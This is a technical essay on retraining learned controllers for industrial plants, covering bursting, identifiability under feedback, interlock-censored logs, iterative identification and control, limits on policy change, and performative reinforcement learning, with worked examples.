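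The instability then provides the missing data. The controller's model predicts that deviations will shrink at a rate of 5, but they grow at a rate of 10. Since $u$ changes by 11 for each unit of $y$, the measured growth means that $11b-c=10$. The steady records had already shown that $b=c$. The two equations give $b=c=1$, so the gain returns to 4 and the plant settles. The new data are steady again, so the drift can start over.

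Tsakalis (1997) proved in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* that, for a broad class of estimators, arbitrarily small disturbances can produce bursts when there is no excitation. The worst-case size of a burst depends on how wide a range of parameter values the estimator allows, and doesn't shrink with the disturbance. Better sensors and a calmer plant therefore don't rule bursts out, though a narrower range limits their size. In Anderson's plant, knowing that $b$ is positive would be enough to prevent the instability.

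### From continuous adaptation to rounds

Repeated offline learning has the same weakness, because data recorded during steady operation do not rule out some combinations of model errors. Each retraining can produce a different combination, depending on sensor noise or the network's random initialisation. The new model would predict the logged data as well as the old one did, so checking prediction error would not reveal the problem.

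Because the policy is frozen within a round, the estimates change only at retraining, when engineers have time to notice that a gain has changed sign. But freezing also prevents the controller from correcting a bad estimate while the plant is running. If engineers deploy the controller with a gain of −11, it keeps that gain until a person or a protective device stops it. The log may then contain a few minutes of instability, which engineers can use in the next retraining if they keep that data.

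The cycle can also use old data for longer than many adaptive estimators, which gradually discount it and so need excitation in every window. If engineers add to the dataset without deleting anything, a single good experiment can constrain the estimates for years, provided the plant doesn't change. They lose this advantage if they train only on the latest batch. They may lose part of it even if they train on everything, because neural networks can fit rare records poorly, and three hours of variation make up only 0.03 per cent of a year's log.

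### Records made under feedback

Even data with plenty of movement may not be enough to identify the plant. Suppose disturbances keep Anderson's plant moving, but the controller always applies $u=-4y$. The log then shows only that deviations shrink at the rate $c+4b=5$. This fits the true values, but also $b=0.5$ with $c=3$, and $b=2$ with $c=-3$. Computing the gain for a pole at −5 from any of these pairs gives 4 again, so retraining seems to confirm the model even though it may fail under a different controller.

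The same ambiguity arises whenever the action is a fixed function of the measurements. Suppose the cooling plant's rules set the water to 7 °C on cool days and 5 °C on hot ones, and the plant uses 8 megawatt-hours on a cool day and 12 on a hot day. The weather could account for all 4 extra megawatt-hours, or for 2, with the colder water accounting for the rest. Both explanations fit every record, but they give different estimates of how much energy warmer water would save on a hot day.

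Luo and colleagues had this problem with the rule-based history of their chiller plants. Their model often ignored the action inputs and predicted energy use from the state alone. Its average error was still low, so they tested it another way. They changed one action in a recorded situation, such as running one chiller instead of two, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change they expected from the data and from cooling experts. The combined result over many such cases became their main criterion for deploying a new model. Even the improved model couldn't learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use. For this reason, they eventually trained only on data from their own controller, in which about 5 per cent of actions were exploratory, even though they had about ten times as many records from the rule-based control.

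Feedback can also bias an estimate. If a crowd warms a building, the controller opens a cooling valve, so the log links open valves with warm air. A simple fit will then underestimate how well the valve cools. Jørgensen and Lee, in *Recent Advances and Challenges in Process Identification*, explain that standard methods avoid this bias only if they also model the disturbances correctly. More data don't remove it. Their review also gives an approximate formula for the random error that remains in a flexible linear model, here for a single input:

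$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat G(\omega)\big)\ \approx\ \frac{n}{N}\,\frac{\Phi_d(\omega)}{\Phi_u^{r}(\omega)} .$$

$\hat G(\omega)$ is the estimated response at frequency $\omega$, $n$ the order of the model, $N$ the number of records and $\Phi_d$ the strength of the disturbances. The denominator, $\Phi_u^{r}$, includes only the input variation that engineers add from outside. The controller's reactions to disturbances contribute almost nothing, even when they are large in the log. Without added variation, the formula gives an infinite variance for any finite number of records.

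Jørgensen and Lee note that a nonlinear or time-varying controller may remove the need for added variation. Combining rounds can help for the same reason. One round of Anderson's plant with a gain of 4 determines $c+4b$, another with a gain of 3 determines $c+3b$, and subtracting the two gives $b$. But if the gains are 4 and 4.01, an error of 0.01 in each measured rate can put the estimate of $b$ off by 2. As the cycle converges and its policies become more alike, each new round adds less information that separates $b$ from $c$.

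### When a good controller collects good data

Data from a good controller can also be the best data for designing the next one. *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance* (Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne, 1996) compares two ways to use a fixed number of measurements on a linear plant. The first is to collect them all without feedback. The second is to use some of them to design a provisional controller and collect the rest while it runs. For certain types of controller, the second way gives better final performance if there are enough measurements. Feedback concentrates the data on the conditions in which the final controller will operate, so the model is most accurate under those conditions.

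That result doesn't contradict the argument about steady operation, because it applies when the model can represent the true plant and the data can identify it. Data from a plant held steady don't meet the second condition. Under feedback, identifying the plant usually requires some deliberate variation first.

The performance lost to that variation can be measured as *regret*, the extra cost a learning controller builds up compared with the best possible one. In *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems*, Ziemann and Sandberg (2022) studied linear plants with random noise and costs that grow with the square of the deviations. They showed that a policy must incur regret if its data are much more informative than the optimal policy's. If the optimal policy's data leave a relevant unknown undetermined, regret over $T$ steps grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt T$.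 Running four times as long then doubles the minimum total regret but halves the minimum regret per step.

Some plants can be learned with less regret than others. According to *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently* (2020), regret can grow as slowly as $\log^2 T$ if engineers already know how actions affect the plant and lack only its internal dynamics. Regret must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt T$ when the effect of actions is unknown and the best controller barely reacts to some changes in the plant's state. A well-tuned plant whose controls hardly move is close to this second case.

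### What interlocks and overrides remove from the log

An *interlock* is a protective device that changes or stops an action when the plant approaches a limit. As a result, the log doesn't show what the original action would have done. Statisticians call such data *censored* because the records show that a value reached a limit but not how far past it the value would have gone.

Suppose the cooling plant runs at 9 °C on ten muggy afternoons, and that without protection humidity would peak at 56, 57 and so on to 65 per cent, an average of 60.5. An interlock acts when humidity reaches 60 and holds it there. The recorded average is then 59, which looks acceptable. If engineers discard the six interrupted afternoons as abnormal operation, the average falls to 57.5, which makes 9 °C look even safer.

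It also matters here whether the log stores the requested action or the delivered one, and the right choice depends on what engineers want to learn. For example, a plant may use a safety filter, which is software that replaces a risky action with the nearest safe one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training value estimates on the delivered action. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, point out that some learning algorithms must store the requested action instead. The learner then treats the plant and its filter as a single system. That works as long as the filter stays in place, but the policy may come to depend on it and perform badly without it.

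*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that a policy trained without knowledge of the filter may keep proposing unsafe actions and triggering overrides, which makes the system oscillate. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reduced this problem in simulation and on a small real drone by training with the filter active and subtracting from the reward a penalty that grew with the size of each correction. The penalty lets the policy learn from overrides, but it doesn't guarantee that the final policy will propose only safe actions.

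Overrides are more complicated on a working plant. In the trials of Luo and colleagues, the building's management system could alter an action before passing it to the equipment. It returned control to the old rules if the learned controller violated a constraint by too much or produced no valid action. Staff on either side could also switch the controller off, and each handover cut the policy's record short.

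### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy for missing excitation is to vary the inputs slightly on purpose. Lazic and colleagues took the safe range for each fan and valve from past operation and varied the settings randomly within it, limiting the size of each step because large changes may wear out hardware. Industrial tests are usually more cautious. Jørgensen and Lee report that they mostly move one input at a time, for fear of unpredictable effects, and that in some plants this misses how the inputs act together. Many controllers keep correcting until the error disappears, so they cancel the slow part of any random signal added to their output. Adding the signal to the setpoint instead preserves more of the slow variation. Either way, the plant spends some time away from its best setting. Learned policies can choose their variation more selectively, as a later section explains.

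Engineers can also stop updating when excitation is poor. With a *dead zone*, an adaptive estimator ignores prediction errors below a threshold, so that noise can't move the estimates. In a simulation by Tsakalis, this made bursts considerably smaller, but the controller followed large changes in its target less accurately. A dead zone needs a reliable bound on the disturbances, and it doesn't provide this protection if the plant slowly changes. Lazic and colleagues used a similar rule once their controller was running. They added a record to the model only if its prediction error exceeded two standard deviations of the noise, so that steady data wouldn't outweigh the rest. In repeated offline learning, engineers could keep the old policy when a batch contains too little variation, though this would delay any improvement.

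A model with fewer unknowns needs less excitation. If a separate test has already shown that $c=1$ in Anderson's plant, steady operation is enough to determine $b$. Lazic and colleagues let each temperature depend only on nearby equipment and used the same parameters for similar parts of the floor. Luo and colleagues kept 50 of 176 available measurements and accepted a higher average prediction error to get a model that responded correctly to actions.

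The danger is leaving something important out of the model. In an example from Åström's slides, *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, the model lacks a constant term of 0.9 that the real process has. The output settles exactly on its target of 1, but the estimated parameter settles at 2.4 instead of the true 1.5. If the missing constant is slightly larger, the system bursts repeatedly.

To deal with overrides, the log should record what the policy requested, what the equipment did, and the time and reason for every intervention and return of control. It should also identify the version of the software that turns requests into commands, which changed several times during the trials of Luo and colleagues. This requires extra instrumentation and careful record-keeping by operators, who may have more urgent work during an upset. Even complete records can't show how high the humidity would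 have risen if an interlock hadn't intervened, but they let engineers treat a reading of 60 per cent as "at least 60" when they train the next policy.

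## How far each new policy may move

Even a complete and varied log describes the plant only under the controllers that have already run it. In the 1990s, many control engineers worked in rounds much like those of offline learning. They fitted a model to operating data, used it to redesign the controller, and recorded new data under the new controller. They found that a model can be accurate under one controller and badly wrong under the next, even though the plant hasn't changed.

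### One model at two gains

Brian Anderson, whose small plant explained bursting, has an equally small example of this. In control engineers' notation, $s$ stands for taking a rate of change, so the plant $dy/dt+y=u$ becomes $1/(s+1)$. Here that expression is only the model. The real plant has an additional lag of a tenth of a second, perhaps because a valve takes time to move:

$$\hat G=\frac{1}{s+1},\qquad G=\frac{1}{(s+1)(0.1s+1)} .$$

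The controller compares the output $y$ with its target $r$ and applies $u=K(r-y)$, where $K$ is the gain. With this feedback in place, the output follows the target according to

$$\frac{K}{s+1+K}\ \text{ in the model},\qquad \frac{K}{0.1s^2+1.1s+1+K}\ \text{ in the plant}.$$

Suppose the target rises by 1. At a gain of 1, the model and the plant both reach 0.43 after one second and settle at 0.5. They differ most in the first fifth of a second, by about 0.06, which ordinary sensor noise could hide. At a gain of 100, the model climbs to 0.99 within a twentieth of a second without overshooting, as it does at every gain. The plant overshoots to 1.56 and oscillates before settling at 0.99. The plant's damping ratio is $\zeta=11/\big(2\sqrt{10(1+K)}\big)=0.17$, and the standard formula $e^{-\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}$ gives an overshoot of 58 per cent.

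A third lag of only 0.01 seconds makes matters worse. The plant's stability then depends on the polynomial

$$0.001s^3+0.111s^2+1.11s+(1+K).$$

A cubic with positive coefficients is stable only if the product of its two middle coefficients exceeds the product of its outer two. Here that means $0.111\times1.11>0.001(1+K)$, so the plant becomes unstable above a gain of about 122. Engineers who raise the gain to 10 might notice the 0.1-second lag and add it to the model. But the corrected model is also stable at every positive gain, so it does not predict that the plant will be unstable at a gain of 150.

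A model that is badly wrong without feedback can also be accurate with it. *Identification for Control* (Gevers, 2005) takes $1/(s+1)$ as the true plant and $1/s$ as the model. Without feedback, a constant input makes the model's output rise forever, while the plant's output levels off. With a feedback gain of 100, the plant's loop is $100/(s+101)$ and the model's is $100/(s+100)$, which are almost identical. Whether a model is good enough therefore depends on the controller that engineers will build from it. That controller doesn't exist yet when they fit the model, which is why researchers turned to working in rounds.

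### Most of the improvement came early

In *Iterative Weighted Least-squares Identification and Weighted LQG Control Design*, Zang, Bitmead and Gevers (1995) simulated the control of a fifth-order plant using third-order models, so no model could be exact. Each round used 2,048 samples. The controller from the initial model, fitted without feedback, had a cost of 11.74, and the best possible controller had a cost of 6.38. Over six rounds the cost fell to 9.54, 8.55, 7.77, 7.05, 6.94 and 6.86, with 96 per cent of the improvement in the first four. The final model resembled the plant much less than the initial one did, but it produced a far better controller because it was accurate at the frequencies that mattered for control.

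In their wider experience, which included an industrial sugar mill, Zang and colleagues found that two or three rounds brought most of the benefit. They warned users not to continue indefinitely, because the scheme can diverge. Gevers (2001), in *A Decade of Progress in Iterative Process Control Design*, describes the same pattern across the field, with large improvements in the first few rounds, very small ones afterwards, and divergence typically only when people kept iterating. *Iterative Correlation-Based Controller Tuning* (2002), by a different group, also reports improvement mainly in the first few rounds and notes that nobody had proved convergence. These are specialists' summaries of experience, without a count of how many attempts diverged, so a plant owner can't use them to estimate how likely divergence is.

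### Why the rounds need not end at the best controller

Hjalmarsson, Gunnarsson and Gevers (1995), in *Optimality and sub-optimality of iterative identification and control design schemes*, showed that such schemes need not converge even to a local optimum when the model is simpler than the plant. The reason is easiest to see when the designers want the plant to follow a prescribed response. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $\hat y$ the output the designers expect and $S$ a fixed filter that depends on the desired response. Then

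$$y-\hat y = S\,\big[\,y(\theta)-G(\theta)\,u(\theta)\,\big].$$

The left side is the control error, the difference between what the plant does and what the designers intended. The right side has the form of an ordinary prediction error, but fitting the model well may not give good control. This is because $\theta$ determines both the model $G$ and, through the controller, the recorded inputs and outputs. Each round adjusts only the model and treats the data from the previous controller as fixed.

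An invented example with a single parameter shows the consequence. Let $V(\theta,\varphi)$ be the squared error of model $\theta$ on data recorded under the controller designed from model $\varphi$, and suppose that

$$V(\theta,\varphi)=(\theta-1-0.5\varphi)^2+0.25\varphi^2 .$$

No available model can remove the last term, and its size depends on which controller was running. The plant's actual cost is $V(\theta,\theta)$.

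| Round | $\theta$ | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Limit | 2 | 1 |

The first round happens to find the best controller. Every later round fits its own data as well as possible but makes control worse, until the cost returns to its starting value. If the best fit depended more strongly on the controller, with a factor of 1.5 instead of 0.5, $\theta$ would grow without limit. Training on all past records, as most users of the cycle do, slows the drift in this example but doesn't change where it ends.

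The 1995 result doesn't cover models that can represent the plant exactly. Even a large neural network can't represent effects that depend on quantities missing from its inputs, and engineers may leave measurements out on purpose, as Luo and colleagues did. The theory concerns simple linear models, so it doesn't prove that neural controllers drift in this way, but it does mean that a falling prediction error is no evidence that the rounds are approaching the best controller.

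### Partial steps and the gap metric

The simplest precaution is to move only part of the way to the new design. In Anderson's example, going a tenth of the way from a gain of 1 to a gain of 100 gives a gain of 10.9. The two-lag plant then overshoots by 16 per cent, compared with 58 per cent after the full step, so the engineers see that the model is wrong while the mistake is still tolerable. But partial steps don't solve the convergence problem. In the one-parameter example, they lead to the same bad limit more slowly.

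To decide how large a step is safe, engineers can compare two numbers. One measures how far apart the model and the plant are, and the other how much error the new controller can tolerate. Codrons, Anderson and Gevers (2002), in *Closed-loop identification with an unstable or nonminimum phase controller*, set out both, using earlier work by Glenn Vinnicombe. The distance is called the ν-gap:

$$\delta_\nu(\hat G,G)=\max_\omega\frac{|\hat G-G|}{\sqrt{1+|\hat G|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|G|^2}} ,$$

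where $\hat G$ and $G$ are the responses of model and plant at frequency $\omega$. It lies between 0 and 1, and the formula holds under a technical condition that Anderson's example meets. For a controller that stabilises the model, the stability margin is

$$b_{\hat G,K}=\min_\omega\frac{|1+\hat GK|}{\sqrt{1+|\hat G|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|K|^2}} .$$

If the margin is larger than the distance, the controller is certain to stabilise the real plant as well.

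For the model $1/(s+1)$ and the plant with three lags, the distance is 0.094. With a gain $K$ of 1 or more, the margin is $1/\sqrt{1+K^2}$. That is 0.71 at a gain of 1, which passes easily, and 0.01 at a gain of 100, which fails. The largest gain that passes is about 10.6, although the plant is stable up to 122. The test is this conservative because it covers every plant within that distance of the model, including worse ones than the real plant. It also checks only stability, so a gain of 10 passes even though the plant overshoots by about 18 per cent.

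Nobody knows the real plant, so engineers have to estimate the distance from data. Records made at a gain of 1 barely show the 0.1-second lag and show almost nothing of the 0.01-second one. An estimate from those records may be too small, in which case the test would approve a gain that is too high.

Codrons and colleagues also found that, for certain controllers, some standard ways of fitting a model to records made under feedback are guaranteed to produce a model that the current controller would destabilise. This happens even though the real plant runs steadily under that controller. Such a model has a margin of zero, and may be impossible to use to certify any new controller. Engineers can check for this before using a learned model by running it with the deployed controller and seeing whether it stays stable.

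Zang and colleagues built a similar test into every round. If the new controller failed the test, they kept the old one and fitted the next model with more weight on the frequencies that threatened stability.

### Windsurfing

The "windsurfer approach" is a complete procedure built on gradual steps. Dehghani, Lanzon and Anderson (2004) trace it to a 1991 paper by Anderson and Robert Kosut. It is named after the way people learn to windsurf. As Kosut (2001) describes it, a beginner first reacts gently, which corresponds to a low gain, and tightens control while learning. When conditions change, the beginner tends to overreact and falls.

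The method starts with a rough model of a stable plant and a cautious controller that is sure to stabilise it. Engineers then widen the *bandwidth*, the range of frequencies over which the controller acts effectively. Anderson (2002), in *Windsurfing Approach to Iterative Control Design*, stresses that each increase should be modest. In the usual procedure, described in *Iterative controller design*, engineers use the same model to design a series of controllers, each slightly faster than the last, and try each one on the plant. When oscillations appear, they stop trusting the model and fit a new one to the latest data.

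Suppose the engineers double the gain each time on the two-lag plant. The model predicts no overshoot, and at a gain of 2 there is none. At 4 the plant overshoots by 2 per cent, at 8 by 11 per cent and at 16 by 23 per cent, so the engineers would notice the extra lag well before they reached a gain of 100. They could then add it to the model and keep doubling, which can also reveal the 0.01-second lag. At a gain of 64, oscillations in the three-lag plant die out less than half as fast as the two-lag model predicts. If the engineers ignored this and doubled the gain again to 128, the plant would become unstable.

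The procedure can also end without reaching the requested performance. If the engineers cannot find a faster controller that passes the stability tests, even with a new model, they stop and report that the goal is unsafe with the models they have. By contrast, most training methods in offline reinforcement learning return a policy whether or not the requested improvement is achievable.

Windsurfing relies on warning signs in the plant's behavior. Lee, Anderson, Kosut and Iven Mareels reported encouraging results in *A new approach to adaptive robust control*, but these came from simulations. In the linear examples above, trouble grows smoothly with the gain, but an interlock that shuts down a chiller at a fixed temperature does so without any such warning.

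### Tuning a controller without a model

The 1995 analysis also led its authors to a method that avoids the mismatch between model error and control error by doing without a model. *Iterative feedback tuning* treats the controller's settings, $\rho$, as the unknowns and tries to reduce a cost directly:

$$J(\rho)=\frac{1}{2N}\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{N}\tilde y_t(\rho)^2+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{N}u_t(\rho)^2\Big].$$

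Here $\tilde y$ is the deviation from the desired output, $u$ is the control input, and $\lambda$ sets how much control effort counts. To improve the settings, engineers need the slope of this cost, which depends on the unknown plant. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and colleagues (1998) explain how to get it from the plant itself. In the full version, each round has three runs under the same controller:

1. Record normal operation.
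2. Subtract the recorded output from the target, and use the difference as the target of a special run. This reveals how the feedback loop responds to its own output.
3. Record normal operation again, so that the noise in the slope estimate is independent of the noise in the first run.

With the third run, the estimated slope is right on average. The new settings are then

$$\rho_{i+1}=\rho_i-\gamma_i R_i^{-1}\,\widehat{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\rho}}(\rho_i),$$

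where $\gamma_i$ is the step size and $R_i$ is a matrix that rescales the step. Before deployment, engineers can compare how the old and new controllers respond at each frequency, and reduce $\gamma_i$ if the change looks too large.

Hjalmarsson and colleagues state conditions under which the settings converge to a point where the slope is zero. The plant must be linear and unchanging, the disturbances must have the same statistics in every run, and every intermediate controller must keep the plant stable. The step sizes must shrink, but their sum must be infinite. Because the theorem assumes that the intermediate controllers are safe, it can't be used to prove their safety.

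The chemical company Solvay applied the method to working plants. It tuned existing PID controllers, a standard industrial type with three main settings, on furnaces, evaporators and distillation columns. After two to six rounds, the variance of the controlled quantity had fallen by between 25 per cent, for flow in an evaporator, and 87 per cent, for a temperature in a distillation column. The measured costs for the column, with the cost that the previous round had predicted, were:

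| Round | Predicted cost | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

These are strong results from real equipment, although the company chose which ones to publish, and one of its engineers was an author. Hjalmarsson and colleagues attribute the jump in the second round to an abnormal disturbance. A rule that restored the old controller whenever the cost rose would have rejected a change that seems to have been sound. But engineers who explain away every bad round will eventually keep a bad controller. Solvay used a constant step size of 1, which the convergence theorem doesn't allow, so its success doesn't confirm the theorem.

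The method suits controllers with few settings. A neural network with thousands of weights would need a far more complicated slope estimate. The special run also caused excessive vibration on some flexible mechanical structures.

### What limits on policy change control

Offline methods such as BREMEN and BRAC also keep a new policy close to earlier behaviour, but they use the usual reinforcement learning limits, which compare only the actions. The ν-gap test concerns how the plant behaves under feedback.

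Similar actions can produce very different behaviour. In Anderson's three-lag plant, raising the controller gain from 120 to 125 increases the response to any given measurement by 4 per cent and makes the plant unstable. Raising it from 1 to 2 doubles every response but does no harm. A limit on how much the actions may change would reject the harmless step sooner than the dangerous one.

Averaging over situations can also hide a large change. Suppose the cooling controller varies its water temperature randomly around a chosen value, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Shifting that value by $d$ degrees gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $d^2/(2\times0.5^2)=2d^2$. A limit of 0.05 therefore permits a shift of up to 0.16 °C if it applies to every situation. If it applies only to the average, the controller could leave that value unchanged in 99 per cent of situations and shift it by 1.6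 °C in the remaining 1 per cent, which might be the muggy afternoons.

Iterative feedback tuning uses fresh data from the current controller to estimate how small changes to it would affect performance, so it never has to evaluate a very different controller. Offline methods reuse old records and can find a large improvement in a single round, which Solvay's method could not do. But they depend much more on how well the old data cover the new policy's behaviour.

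### Limits per round and limits overall

Each of these limits is relative to the latest controller or the latest data, and both change from one round to the next. Suppose the managers of the cooling plant remove their 9 °C ceiling, and the log already contains plenty of operation at 9 °C. The engineers allow each new policy to go at most 1 °C beyond the logged settings. A protective device shuts the chiller down if the water rises above 11 °C, but this has never happened, so the log contains no sign of the cutoff.

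In the first round the policy moves to 10 °C, energy use falls, and 10 °C becomes a recorded setting. In the second it moves to 11 °C and saves more. In the third it requests 12 °C and the chiller shuts down. Every step followed the rule, and the engineers grew more confident with each round of data until the shutdown. Rising humidity might have warned them earlier that the water was getting too warm, but not in dry weather.

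If each round may move the policy by a distance $\delta$, $k$ rounds may move it by $k\delta$. The total can grow even faster with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Ten shifts of 0.16 °C in the same direction add up to 1.6 °C, and the divergence between the first policy and the last is 5, a hundred times the limit for one round.

Shrinking the steps would limit the policy's total movement. If the allowance halves each time, from 1 °C to 0.5 °C and then 0.25 °C, the total always stays under 2 °C, so the policy stays below 11 °C. But this works only because the first step was small enough, and the policy could never reach a better setting 3 °C away. The convergence theorem for iterative feedback tuning requires the sum of the step sizes to be infinite so that the method can reach a distant optimum.

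Another option is to measure every policy's distance from the original controller instead of the latest one. This limits the total movement, but it also limits the improvement, and the original controller may be a poor centre for the permitted range. Checking each new policy's performance against a baseline, which a later section covers, does not replace a limit on movement, because the policies at 10 and 11 °C both beat the old rules and would pass a check against them.

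The direct remedy is a fixed outer limit that retraining cannot change. For example, the software could refuse any request above 10 °C. Choosing that number takes knowledge from outside the log, such as the manufacturer's documentation, the interlock settings and commissioning tests. The limit also needs a margin for error. If the water must not exceed 11 °C, but it can overshoot the request by 0.6 °C and the sensor may read 0.3 °C too low, the highest safe request is 10.1 °C.

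Software can enforce a limit on requests exactly, but enforcing a limit on humidity still depends on a model's predictions. In Anderson's example, the outer limit is a gain of 122, and engineers can calculate it only if they know about a 0.01-second lag. A neural policy has no single gain to limit. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) quotes Åström's warning that "the cardinal sin in control is to believe that the plant is given", and questions recent calls to design controllers from data without modelling the plant. The need to calculate outer limits is a strong reason to keep some of that modelling, even where the policy comes entirely from data.

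When engineers don't know where the danger begins, they can set the outer limit at the edge of long-established operation and accept that the policy may never find better settings beyond it. They can also extend the limit through separate tests, with staff present and the old controller ready to take over. A Siemens method described in a later section instead widens its safety zone as data accumulate, so engineers still need to know something about where the widening must stop. Managers who can change the limit need the same knowledge. If they raise it by a degree whenever the policy has run at the limit for a month without trouble, it becomes another limit on how far the policy moves per round.

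## When the plant changes between rounds

An outer limit reflects the plant's condition when the limit was calculated. Two years later, the pumps may have worn, the building may have new tenants, and water at 10 °C may no longer keep the air dry. The methods described so far mostly treat the plant as fixed while the controller changes. In practice both change, and the dataset records only their combined effect.

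### Three causes of a changed dataset

The latest records from the cooling plant may differ from the older ones because the new policy visits different states of an unchanged plant. A policy that sets 8 °C on dry days produces records of warm coils and a lightly loaded chiller, conditions the old rules rarely produced. The chiller would have behaved the same way a year earlier if anyone had tried 8 °C.

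Another cause is *exogenous drift*, which would occur whatever policy was running. For example, refrigerant may leak, a summer may be unusually hot, or a refinery may start receiving heavier crude oil.

The remaining cause is *performative change*, where the plant or its rewards change in response to the policy. If warmer water makes the offices stuffy, tenants may bring in portable coolers, whose waste heat adds to the cooling load. Operators who have seen a controller handle start-ups badly may step in earlier, so the next policy runs on a plant that behaves differently.

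*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates covariate shift, in which only the mix of situations changes, from concept shift, in which the same situation leads to a different outcome. A controller that visits new states causes a covariate shift. Drift and performative change can take either form. Concept shift does more harm to retraining because it makes the old records wrong about the current plant.

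Whether a change counts as performative also depends on what the sensors measure. A policy that slows the water through a condenser lets deposits settle in the tubes. If the state included the thickness of the deposits, this buildup would be an ordinary consequence of an action in an unchanged plant. Few plants measure that thickness, so in the training data the plant seems to change in response to the policy.

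### Telling the causes apart

Engineers can test whether the plant itself has changed, or only the states it visits, by checking how well a model fitted to the old records predicts new records within the old support. If the errors there are no larger than before, the plant probably still responds as it did. Errors outside the old support aren't evidence of change, because they may come from extrapolation.

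Engineers can test for drift by briefly rerunning an old policy. Suppose the new policy used 9.5 megawatt-hours on a typical summer day in its first month and 10.2 a year later. The engineers bring back the old rules, which used to use 10, for a week of similar weather. If the old rules now use 10.7, energy use has risen by the same amount under both policies, which suggests that the plant has worn. If they still use 10, the increase occurs only under the new policy. This could happen because tenants switch on portable coolers when the new policy leaves the air stuffy, or because a pump that only the new policy uses has worn.

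A result of 10.7 doesn't prove that the drift has a cause outside the policy. If the new policy's low water flow fouled the condenser, the deposits would still be there during the week of the rerun. To find out whether the policy caused them, engineers have to either alternate the policies, cleaning the tubes before each period and making each period long enough for deposits to build up, or compare the plant with a similar one that kept the old rules.

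Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, used alternation to test statistically whether a system's predictions change the data it later receives. Ordinary drift detectors can show that data have changed, but not why. The new test replaces the deployed model's predictions with a fixed pattern, swaps the pattern at regular intervals, and checks whether the data change with the swaps. On synthetic data, longer intervals made an effect more likely to be detected. When the predictions had no effect on the data, the test still raised an alarm in up to 20 per cent of runs.

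Luo and colleagues used a similar design in their trials, alternating learned and conventional control day by day. Daily alternation can show a response that develops within hours. Deposits that build up over months would affect both controllers' days equally, so the comparison would not detect them.

### Performative reinforcement learning

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, made the plant's response part of the learning problem. Deploying policy $\pi$ produces an environment $M(\pi)$ with its own transition probabilities $P_\pi$ and rewards $r_\pi$. Let $V_{\pi}^{\pi'}$ be the return of policy $\pi'$ in the environment that $\pi$ produces. Two kinds of policy are then worth looking for:

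$$\text{stable: }\ \pi_S\in\arg\max_{\pi'}V_{\pi_S}^{\pi'},\qquad\qquad \text{optimal: }\ \pi_P\in\arg\max_{\pi}V_{\pi}^{\pi}.$$

A *performatively stable* policy is the best one for the plant as it behaves under that policy, so retraining gives no reason to change it. A *performatively optimal* policy performs best once the plant has responded to it. Retraining on current data optimizes the policy for the current plant, so if the process converges, it converges to a stable policy.

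Mandal and colleagues show the difference with one state and two actions. If the policy chooses action $a$ a share $\theta$ of the time, $a$ earns $0.5-\varepsilon\theta$ and $b$ earns $0.5+\varepsilon\theta$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ the rewards are:

| Share of $a$ | Reward for $a$ | Reward for $b$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.500 |
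| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.300 |

The optimal policy uses $a$ 25% of the time. But $b$ earns more than $a$ in the data collected under that policy, so retraining drops $a$. The reward for $b$ then falls to 0.5, and the policy keeps using only $b$ because $a$ now looks no better. On a plant, $a$ might be a flushing cycle that earns less than normal operation but keeps normal operation productive. The retrained policy would stop flushing, and the data would support that decision in every round.

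### When retraining converges

The idea of stability comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which studies predictions that influence what they predict. Under smoothness and curvature conditions, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\epsilon\beta/\mu$, so retraining converges if this factor is below 1. Here $\epsilon$ measures how far the data shift when the model changes, $\beta$ how strongly the shifted data affect the slope of the training loss, and $\mu$ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

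Suppose that for every degree the policy warms the water, the best setting for the adapted building moves by half a degree. The distance to the stable setting then halves every round. If the best setting moves by 1.2 degrees instead, the distance grows by 20 per cent a round. The arithmetic is similar for the controller redesigns that failed to converge, although in that case the plant stayed the same and the model was too simple.

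If the plant responds abruptly to a policy change, there may be no stable policy. Suppose tenants switch on portable coolers when the water is at 8 °C, and the extra heat makes 6 °C the best setting. At 6 °C they switch the coolers off, and 8 °C is best again. Retraining then alternates between the two settings forever.

Mandal and colleagues proved convergence for reinforcement learning under two conditions. Rewards and transition probabilities must change smoothly with the policy, at rates of at most $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_p$. Training must also subtract a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert d\rVert^2$, where $d$ lists how often the policy uses each combination of state and action, with later uses discounted. The penalty favours policies that spread their use evenly. With $S$ states, it must satisfy

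$$\lambda>\frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\epsilon_r+5S\epsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

For ten states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and weak responses of $\epsilon_r=0.01$ and $\epsilon_p=0.001$, $\lambda$ must exceed about 266,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return is at most 10, while the penalty is at least 660,000. Training would then choose policies almost entirely for their evenness. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may converge with a much smaller penalty, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

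When engineers have only a finite set of records, the proof also requires those records to cover the relevant states and actions.

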